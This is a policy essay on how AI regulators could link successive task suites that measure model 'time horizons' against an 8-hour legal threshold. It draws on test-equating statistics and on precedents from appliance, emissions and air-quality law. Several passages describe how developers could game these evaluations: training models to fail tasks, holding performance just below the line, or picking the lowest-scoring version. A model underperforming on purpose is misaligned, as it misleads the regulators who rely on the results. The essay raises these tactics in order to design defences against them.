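A regulator can avoid a long chain by linking the newest suite directly to the first one. In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg compared direct links with chains of two and three links on Sweden's college admissions test. The results were similar because candidates' scores were distributed similarly in all four administrations. Wiberg then simulated 39 cases 500 times each, many with differences in candidates' ability or test difficulty. Errors were always smallest with the direct link and largest with the longest chain.

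The simulated direct links used anchors as good as those in the chains. A regulator might not have such good anchors, because after four years some of its original tasks may have leaked or stopped working. Frontier models may also pass nearly all of the original tasks. But frozen reference models with time horizons near 8 hours would still be useful, since their abilities do not change and they would fail many tasks on both suites.

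The regulator could calculate the link both through the chain and directly, then average the two results. Suppose the chain has an error of 0.4 doublings and the direct link an error of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the most precise weighted average gives the direct link 64% of the weight and has an error of 0.24. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both calculations use some of the same data. *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating* (Battauz, 2011) gives a method for averaging links that follow different paths between the same two tests, and for calculating standard errors for the result.

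Comparing the two paths can also expose a fault. If the chain subtracts 0.5 doublings and the direct link subtracts 0.1, the gap of 0.4 is less than its standard error of 0.5, so chance could explain it. A gap of 1.2 would justify looking for a damaged anchor or a change in test conditions.

However, a regulator shouldn't rely on the first suite alone. Wiberg cites a textbook by Kolen and Brennan that recommends keeping the number of links back to the first test small, but also not linking to the same old test too often. Wiberg also cites earlier research in which linking to two or three old tests gave more stable results than linking to one. The regulator could link every new suite to the previous two, and also to the first suite every few years.

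### What old SAT tests revealed

SAT developers have linked new tests to old ones for decades. To check the scale, researchers have given an old test again, equated it directly with a newer one, and compared the resulting score conversion for the old test with its original conversion. Any difference is drift that built up over the links in between.

*The Stability of the SAT-Verbal Score Scale* (Stewart, 1966) found that the verbal scale was very stable from 1953 to 1963. But a candidate who scored 500 in 1963 might have been only as able as one who scored 465 to 480 in 1948. Most of that shift apparently happened between 1948 and 1953, so a scale can move a lot in a few years and then hardly at all for a decade.

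Different parts of a test can also drift in opposite directions. In *A Scale Drift Study* (Liu, Curley and Low, 2009), candidates in 2005 took tests from 1994 and 2001. The verbal scale had drifted upwards and the mathematics scale downwards by a similar amount. These drifts would largely have cancelled out in a combined score, so a regulator should check software and cybersecurity tasks separately even if the overall scale looks stable.

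In *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012) later compared tests from 2005 and 2010. Reading and mathematics scores had drifted upwards by no more than 5 points on average, on a scale from 200 to 800, which they thought accumulated random errors could explain. The writing scale had risen by 11 points, which they thought might have other causes.

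These drifts are fairly small, but the SAT has far more test-takers than a regulator would have AI models. But the regulator has the advantage of being able to run an old suite on frozen models whenever it likes. It should use reference models that predate any leak of the old tasks, since newer models might find those tasks easier because they saw them in training.

### How likely is a model at 7.4 hours to be above the line?

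The model with a linked result of 7.4 hours is at 8.8 in log2 minutes, which is 0.107 doublings below the 8-hour line. Suppose the regulator has enough tasks to reduce the measurement error to 0.3 doublings, and four refreshes have raised the linking error to 0.4. The total error is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 doublings.

The 8-hour line is then only 0.107/0.5, or 0.21, standard errors above the model's result. If the regulator considered each doubling of time horizon in this range equally likely before the test (a flat prior), the chance that the model's true time horizon is above 8 hours is about 42%.

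Other evidence could change the answer. If the model's scores on other tests suggested a time horizon of 10 hours, also with an error of 0.5 doublings, combining the two estimates would raise the chance to 62%. The developer would presumably dispute the choice of those tests.

Better linking would not settle this case, because the result is so close to the line. Even with no linking error, the chance would be 36%. With a total error of 0.5 doublings, the regulator could be 95% sure that a model was below the line only if its linked result was under 4.5 hours, and 95% sure that it was above the line only if the result was over 14.1 hours.

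Linking error matters more when several models are near the 8-hour line. Suppose five models all have linked results of 7.4 hours. Because they share the linking error of 0.4 doublings, the chance that all five are really above 8 hours is about 15%. If their errors were independent, it would be about 1%.

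## What should the law do when a recalibration moves a model across the line?

Statistics can show how likely a model is to be on the wrong side of an 8-hour line, but the law must still specify which result counts and what happens to the developers. No law appears to set a limit in hours of human work, so legislators have not yet faced this question for time horizons.

### The limits in existing laws and bills

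The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model falls into that category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations).

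Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend its thresholds and add to its benchmarks when they no longer reflect the state of the art. The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples, and the annex also mentions a model's autonomy. The Commission can amend the annex too, under *Article 52*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The EU could therefore adopt a time-horizon line, and later change the tasks behind it, without passing a new statute.

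The Commission wants its threshold to continue to identify the most advanced models, so the threshold is supposed to move. A refresh that raised every model's result equally would hardly matter there, because the same models would still be the most advanced. But the hypothetical eight-hour law applies at a level of ability that lawmakers consider risky, however many models have reached it, so a shift in the scale changes whom the law covers.

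A compute threshold needs no linking, since an operation is the same every year. But training methods improve, so models just under a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Computing also gets cheaper. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objected for these reasons that a draft bill by Anthropic, which uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, would eventually cover much smaller companies.

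California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The US Congress has three serious bills before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The original version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, scaled its duties to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

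The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A growth limit would be even more exposed to a change of test than a fixed line, because the change could affect any company whose growth was close to the limit, not just those with models near a particular level. Suppose a company has to stay under two doublings of time horizon a year. Its best model improves by 1.8 doublings, but the regulator switches that year to a suite that raises results by 0.3 doublings. Measured growth is then 2.1 doublings, and the company has broken its limit.

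### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits in a different unit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them crosses until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

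Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Even comparing two companies' models on this measure requires a conversion. AI models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/16. One reads the word as two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits of surprise per token. The other reads it as four tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2,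 or 1 bit per token. They predict the word equally well, but the second looks twice as good. Measuring surprise per character would fix this particular problem.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) observes that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse and so appear further from the limit.

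On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that perplexity is an excellent research tool but, as a limit, is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The measurement leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, so a perplexity limit would push developers to get more from that stage.

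Good evidence supports Kaplan's point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining result but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rises about half as fast as it does among the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a fixed perplexity limit would allow more capable models each year.

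A time-horizon test runs on the finished model, so its result includes the gains from reinforcement learning. That is an advantage for a law about what models can do. But a developer that wants to stay under the line can manipulate this test as well by training its model to fail certain tasks.

### Convert the result, or trust the new test?

Suppose a model measured 7.6 hours on last year's suite and measures 9.1 hours on this year's. The link subtracts 0.3 doublings, which converts the new result to 7.4 hours.

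One position is that the converted result, 7.4 hours, should count. The legislature chose 8 hours when the old tasks defined what an hour meant, and the developer planned its release on that basis. If the regulator used the unconverted result, its choice of easier tasks would lower the limit without a vote.

The opposing position is that 9.1 hours should count because the new suite is better, with more long tasks and fewer faulty ones. On this view, the model was above the line all along, last year's result was a mistake, and nobody has a right to keep benefiting from it.

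Trusting the new test makes duties hard to predict. A developer could need a safety audit for a product it has already sold, and customers who built services on the model might lose access during the audit. Converting results to the old scale puts the burden on the public. If the original tasks were 0.3 doublings too hard for AI, the conversion preserves that error, and the law takes effect at a true time horizon of about 9.8 hours for as long as the scale is used.

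If the new suite gave lower results, the two sides would swap arguments. Developers would favor the new suite as the better measure, while the public would want to keep the old scale. This is a strong reason to set the rule in the statute, before anyone knows whether a new suite will raise or lower results.

I think the choice depends mainly on why the legislature picked 8 hours.

Lawmakers may have chosen 8 hours because it is a working day and they wanted to cover models that can do a day's skilled work unsupervised. In that case, the line should stay at 8 hours, since a more accurate measurement of human hours serves that purpose better. But they may instead have chosen it because a particular model that experts found worrying measured 8 hours. Then the line represents that model's ability and should move with the scale. A statute could settle this in one sentence by saying whether the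 hours or the reference models stay fixed.

Calculation mistakes need separate treatment. When METR corrected its curve-fitting in March 2026, no task or model had changed, and the earlier figures were not what the method was supposed to produce. A regulator should correct such an error even if the correction changes a developer's duties. Still, if lawmakers had based their 8-hour line on the uncorrected figures, the line would have had to drop to about 6.6 hours to keep a model like Claude Opus 4.6, whose result fell 17%, in the same position relative to it.

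### Why models just under the line are affected most

A shift of 0.3 doublings changes the status only of models within 0.3 doublings of the line. If twenty models were spread evenly from 2 to 32 hours on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain five, and the shift would move one or two of them across the line.

Models would cluster just below a legal line, though. A developer whose next model would measure 9 hours has a reason to hold back its performance slightly and release it at 7.5 hours. If five developers did this, a recalibration that raised measurements by only 0.1 doublings would move all five models across the line at once.

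Some models would also measure below the line by luck. If the line is 8 hours, a model with a true time horizon of 9 hours and a measurement error of 0.3 doublings has a 29% chance of measuring below it. If the developer can submit three slightly different versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one measures below the line is 64%. The developer would release that version, and its result would probably rise at the next refresh even if the new suite were no easier. In practice, the errors of versions tested on the same tasks are partly correlated, so the advantage would be smaller. A regulator could remove most of it by averaging the results of closely related versions.

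This is a reason to have less sympathy for developers just under the line. Some chose to take the risk and could have left a wider margin, but others simply built a model of that size, and the regulator usually can't tell them apart.

### How US law converts appliance standards

US appliance law has had a rule for this situation since 1987. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a product's energy use as the amount determined by the official test procedure, so a new procedure can put a refrigerator over the legal limit even though it uses no more electricity than before.

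Section 6293(e) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Test procedures*, addresses this problem for energy standards. The Secretary of Energy must first determine how much, if at all, a proposed test procedure would change measured efficiency or energy use. If it would change either, the Secretary must amend the standard in the same rulemaking. To find the new standard, the department uses the new procedure to test a representative sample of products that only just meet the old standard, then averages the results.

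For example, suppose the limit is 500 kilowatt-hours a year, and three refrigerators that just meet it measure 520, 540 and 560 on the new test. The new limit is 540. The third refrigerator exceeds it but still complies, because the law treats existing models that met the old standard, and later revisions with the same energy use, as meeting the new one.

A regulator could convert a time-horizon line in the same way. It would take models that measured about 8 hours on the old suite and run them on the new one. If three such models measured 8.6, 9.8 and 11.1 hours, the new line would be their geometric mean, 9.8 hours. Raising the line from 8 to 9.8 hours has the same effect as subtracting 0.29 doublings from every new result, so this is a form of linking with reference models. Its advantage is that it uses only models near the line, where the legal decision is made.

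The appliance method needs many products close to the standard, and there may be only two or three AI models close to 8 hours. With so few, one model that happens to suit the new tasks could move the line by an hour or more. Choosing models because they measured close to 8 hours also lets luck affect the line. If developers had selected versions that measured low, those models would do better on the new suite by chance alone, and the new line would be too high.

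Permanent protection is also riskier for AI. A refrigerator that slightly exceeds a limit will only ever waste a little electricity. An AI model can become more capable without retraining if someone gives it better tools, and many people can use it at once. A law could protect a model for a limited time, such as a year, and end the protection early if the developer retrains the model or substantially improves its tools.

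### Why carmakers had a reason to inflate their results

The EU had to make a similar conversion when it replaced its laboratory test for car emissions. The old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), was undemanding and outdated. The new one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), is longer and faster, so the same car usually emits more carbon dioxide per kilometre on it. The EU's target for average emissions from new cars was 95 grams per kilometre on the old test.

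The EU used both scales for several years. New types of car had to take the WLTP test from September 2017, and a computer simulation estimated what each would have emitted on the NEDC. The NEDC figures decided whether manufacturers met their targets up to 2020. For 2021, EU Regulation 2019/631 converted each manufacturer's target with this formula:

2021 WLTP target = 2020 WLTP emissions × (2020 NEDC target / 2020 NEDC emissions)

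Suppose a manufacturer's cars averaged 100 grams on the NEDC, where its target was 95, and 120 grams on the WLTP. Its new target is 120 × 0.95, or 114 grams. The manufacturer is about 5% above its target on either scale, so the conversion neither helps nor hurts it.

The weakness was that manufacturers supplied the numbers and could declare a higher WLTP figure than their cars had produced in the test. A higher figure in 2020 meant an easier target afterwards. In 2018, the European Commission found that declared values were on average about 4.5% above measured ones. If the manufacturer in the example declared 125.4 grams instead of 120, its target would be 119.1. If it then went back to declaring the true figures, it would need to cut emissions by less than 1% instead of 5%.

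In response, the EU required manufacturers to report the measured values and used those values to set the baseline for its 2025 and 2030 targets.

AI developers would have the same incentive if they ran the reference models themselves. The better those models did on the new suite compared with the old one, the higher the converted line would be. A developer could raise the line without falsifying anything, by giving its old model carefully tuned prompts on the new tasks and leaving the old settings for the old tasks. The regulator should therefore run both suites itself, with the same settings, on stored copies of the models.

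### Correcting air-pollution data after the fact

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the other position when it found that a widely used air monitor, Teledyne's T640, tended to read too high compared with the EPA's reference method. The T640 estimates the mass of fine particles from the light they scatter, while the reference method collects the particles on a filter and weighs them.

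Teledyne developed a correction for its monitors, and in 2024 the EPA also applied it to past T640 data in its national database. The EPA treated the old readings as errors. Appliance law would instead have kept the old scale and adjusted the pollution limit to match.

Correcting the past readings mattered because the annual limit applies to a three-year average. The EPA lowered that limit to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024. Suppose a town's true level was 8.5 every year, but its monitor read 10 in the two years before the correction and 8.5 in the year after. If the old data were left uncorrected, the average would be 9.5 and the town would appear to break the limit.

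The EPA's approach was sound because the agency could independently check which readings were wrong, by putting a filter next to the monitor and weighing the particles. In AI testing, if a model measures 7.6 hours on one suite and 9.1 on another, both results come from samples of tasks, and no independent measurement shows the true value. Careful human timings can reveal that a task's recorded length was wrong, but they can't show which set of eight-hour tasks is the right one.

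A regulator could follow the EPA if it can demonstrate a fault, such as a scorer that rejected correct answers or an error in a formula. It should then recalculate every affected result, including those that went in developers' favour. If it has only replaced one reasonable sample of tasks with another, the appliance rule is the better guide, and the regulator should convert.

### Transition rules compared

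The table applies several possible rules to the same model, which measured 7.6 hours on the old suite and 9.1 hours on the new one, with the new result converting to 7.4 hours. The last two rules use the margins for 95% confidence when the total error is 0.5 doublings.

| Rule | Result that counts | Does the developer have duties? |
|---|---|---|
| The new suite decides | 9.1 hours | Yes |
| The converted result decides | 7.4 hours | No |
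| Version in force at filing, if the developer filed before the refresh | 7.6 hours | No |
| Overlap, with duties if either raw result is over the line | 7.6 and 9.1 hours | Yes |
| Overlap, with duties only if both raw results are over the line | 7.6 and 9.1 hours | No |
| Protection for models already cleared | 7.6 hours | No, until the protection ends |
| Duties only from 14.1 hours | 7.4 hours | No |
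| Exemption only below 4.5 hours | 7.4 hours | Yes |

Running the old and new suites together for a period gives the regulator data for the link between them and gives developers time to adjust. US appliance law allows manufacturers 180 days before their claims about energy use must rest on a new test procedure, and up to 180 more in cases of hardship. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon triples in 180 days. An AI regulator could instead run both suites for only a month or two before the refresh, and keep using the old suite to decide which models are over the line until the link is published.

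Fixing the version at filing lets a developer know before the test begins which tasks will apply. But a developer that expected the new suite to give higher results would submit its model just before the change, perhaps before it had finished training. The rule would have to cover only the exact model submitted, so that a developer could not file an early version and release a stronger one under the same result.

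Publishing the conversion before the results keeps the regulator from adjusting it to reach a preferred outcome. A bill in a February report of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would similarly bar a new appliance standard until the Energy Department has published any new test procedure the standard needs. For AI, the regulator could calculate the link constant from its reference models and publish it before testing any new model. It could also invite comments, as the appliance law requires for at least 60 days. If it needed new models' results to estimate the difficulty of the anchor tasks, it could publish only the method in advance. It should not publish the tasks in either case.

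A recalibration can also move a model with duties below the line. If the model measures 7.8 hours after a refresh, its developer will ask to be released from those duties. EU law lets the provider of a designated model request a reassessment, but only with new reasons and at least six months after the designation.

Another option is to set a lower line for ending a developer's duties than for starting them. Suppose each refresh shifts results by a random 0.2 doublings and a model is exactly at 8 hours. With a single line at 8 hours, its developer has a 50% chance of losing its duties at the next refresh, and might regain them a year later. If the model had to fall below 7 hours for the duties to end, the chance would be 17%. Developers' duties would change less often, but some developers would keep them for longer than their models justified.

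### Who bears the doubt?

The last two rules in the table use guard bands, which are margins between the legal limit and the result at which the authorities act. Many police forces, for example, allow drivers a few extra miles per hour before fining them. The 95% limits of 4.5 and 14.1 hours are each 0.82 doublings from the line.

Between those two results, the law has to decide who carries the risk of error. This table shows how often each choice goes wrong for two models whose true time horizons are well away from the line:

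| Duties begin at a linked result of | Who bears the doubt | Chance that a true 6-hour model gets duties | Chance that a true 12-hour model escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1 hours | The public | 1% | 68% |
| 8 hours | Both | 20% | 12% |
| 4.5 hours | Developers | 79% | Under 1% |

For the most advanced models, the choice mainly affects when duties begin. At 3.6 months per doubling, a margin of 0.82 doublings equals about three months. Duties would begin that much late if the law resolved doubt in developers' favor, and that much early if it resolved doubt in the public's favor. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours that stayed on the market could avoid the duties for much longer.

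The familiar 95% standard is more lopsided than it looks. Requiring 95% confidence that a model is above the line before imposing duties makes sense only if a needless duty is 19 times as harmful as a missed one, since 0.95/0.05 is 19. In general, if m is the harm from missing a model and n is the harm from imposing needless duties, the regulator should act when

probability that the model is above the line > n / (n + m)

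If missing a model above the line is four times as harmful as regulating one below it, the regulator should act once the probability that a model is above the line reaches 20%. If the error is 0.5 doublings and every time horizon in this range was equally likely beforehand, that happens at a linked result of 6.0 hours.

The ratio depends on the duty. Filing a report is a small burden for a developer, so the law could require it from a result of 5 or 6 hours. Blocking a release is a much larger burden, so a legislature might reasonably demand strong evidence first. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would reserve blocking for very serious threats, and its headline gives the alternative limit as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A time horizon is weak evidence of harm of that kind, so a result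 above the line would be a better reason to examine a model more closely than to ban it.

Existing laws often put much of the burden of proof on the company. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the authorities within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold. The provider can use evidence about the model's capabilities to argue that it does not present systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

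US appliance rules allocate uncertainty more finely. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2011) sets out sampling plans for deciding whether products comply. For refrigerators, the manufacturer's reported energy use must be at least the average of the units it tested or the upper 95% confidence limit divided by 1.10, whichever is higher. A manufacturer whose units vary a lot therefore has to report a higher figure, but it can test more units to narrow the confidence interval.

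An AI developer could also pay for more testing, but that would reduce only the measurement error. This error is 0.3 doublings, and it combines with a linking error of 0.4 to give the total of 0.5. Even with unlimited testing, the highest result that qualifies for an exemption would rise only from 4.5 to 5.1 hours. A model that stayed at 4.8 hours through the extra tests would then be exempt, but one that stayed at 6 hours would not.

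Holding that remaining doubt against the developer seems unfair, since the regulator chose to change the suite and only the regulator can improve the link. The law could count only measurement error against developers, which would exempt models with linked results below 5.7 hours. The public would then bear the risk of a bad link, and the regulator would have to justify that risk whenever it replaced its tasks.
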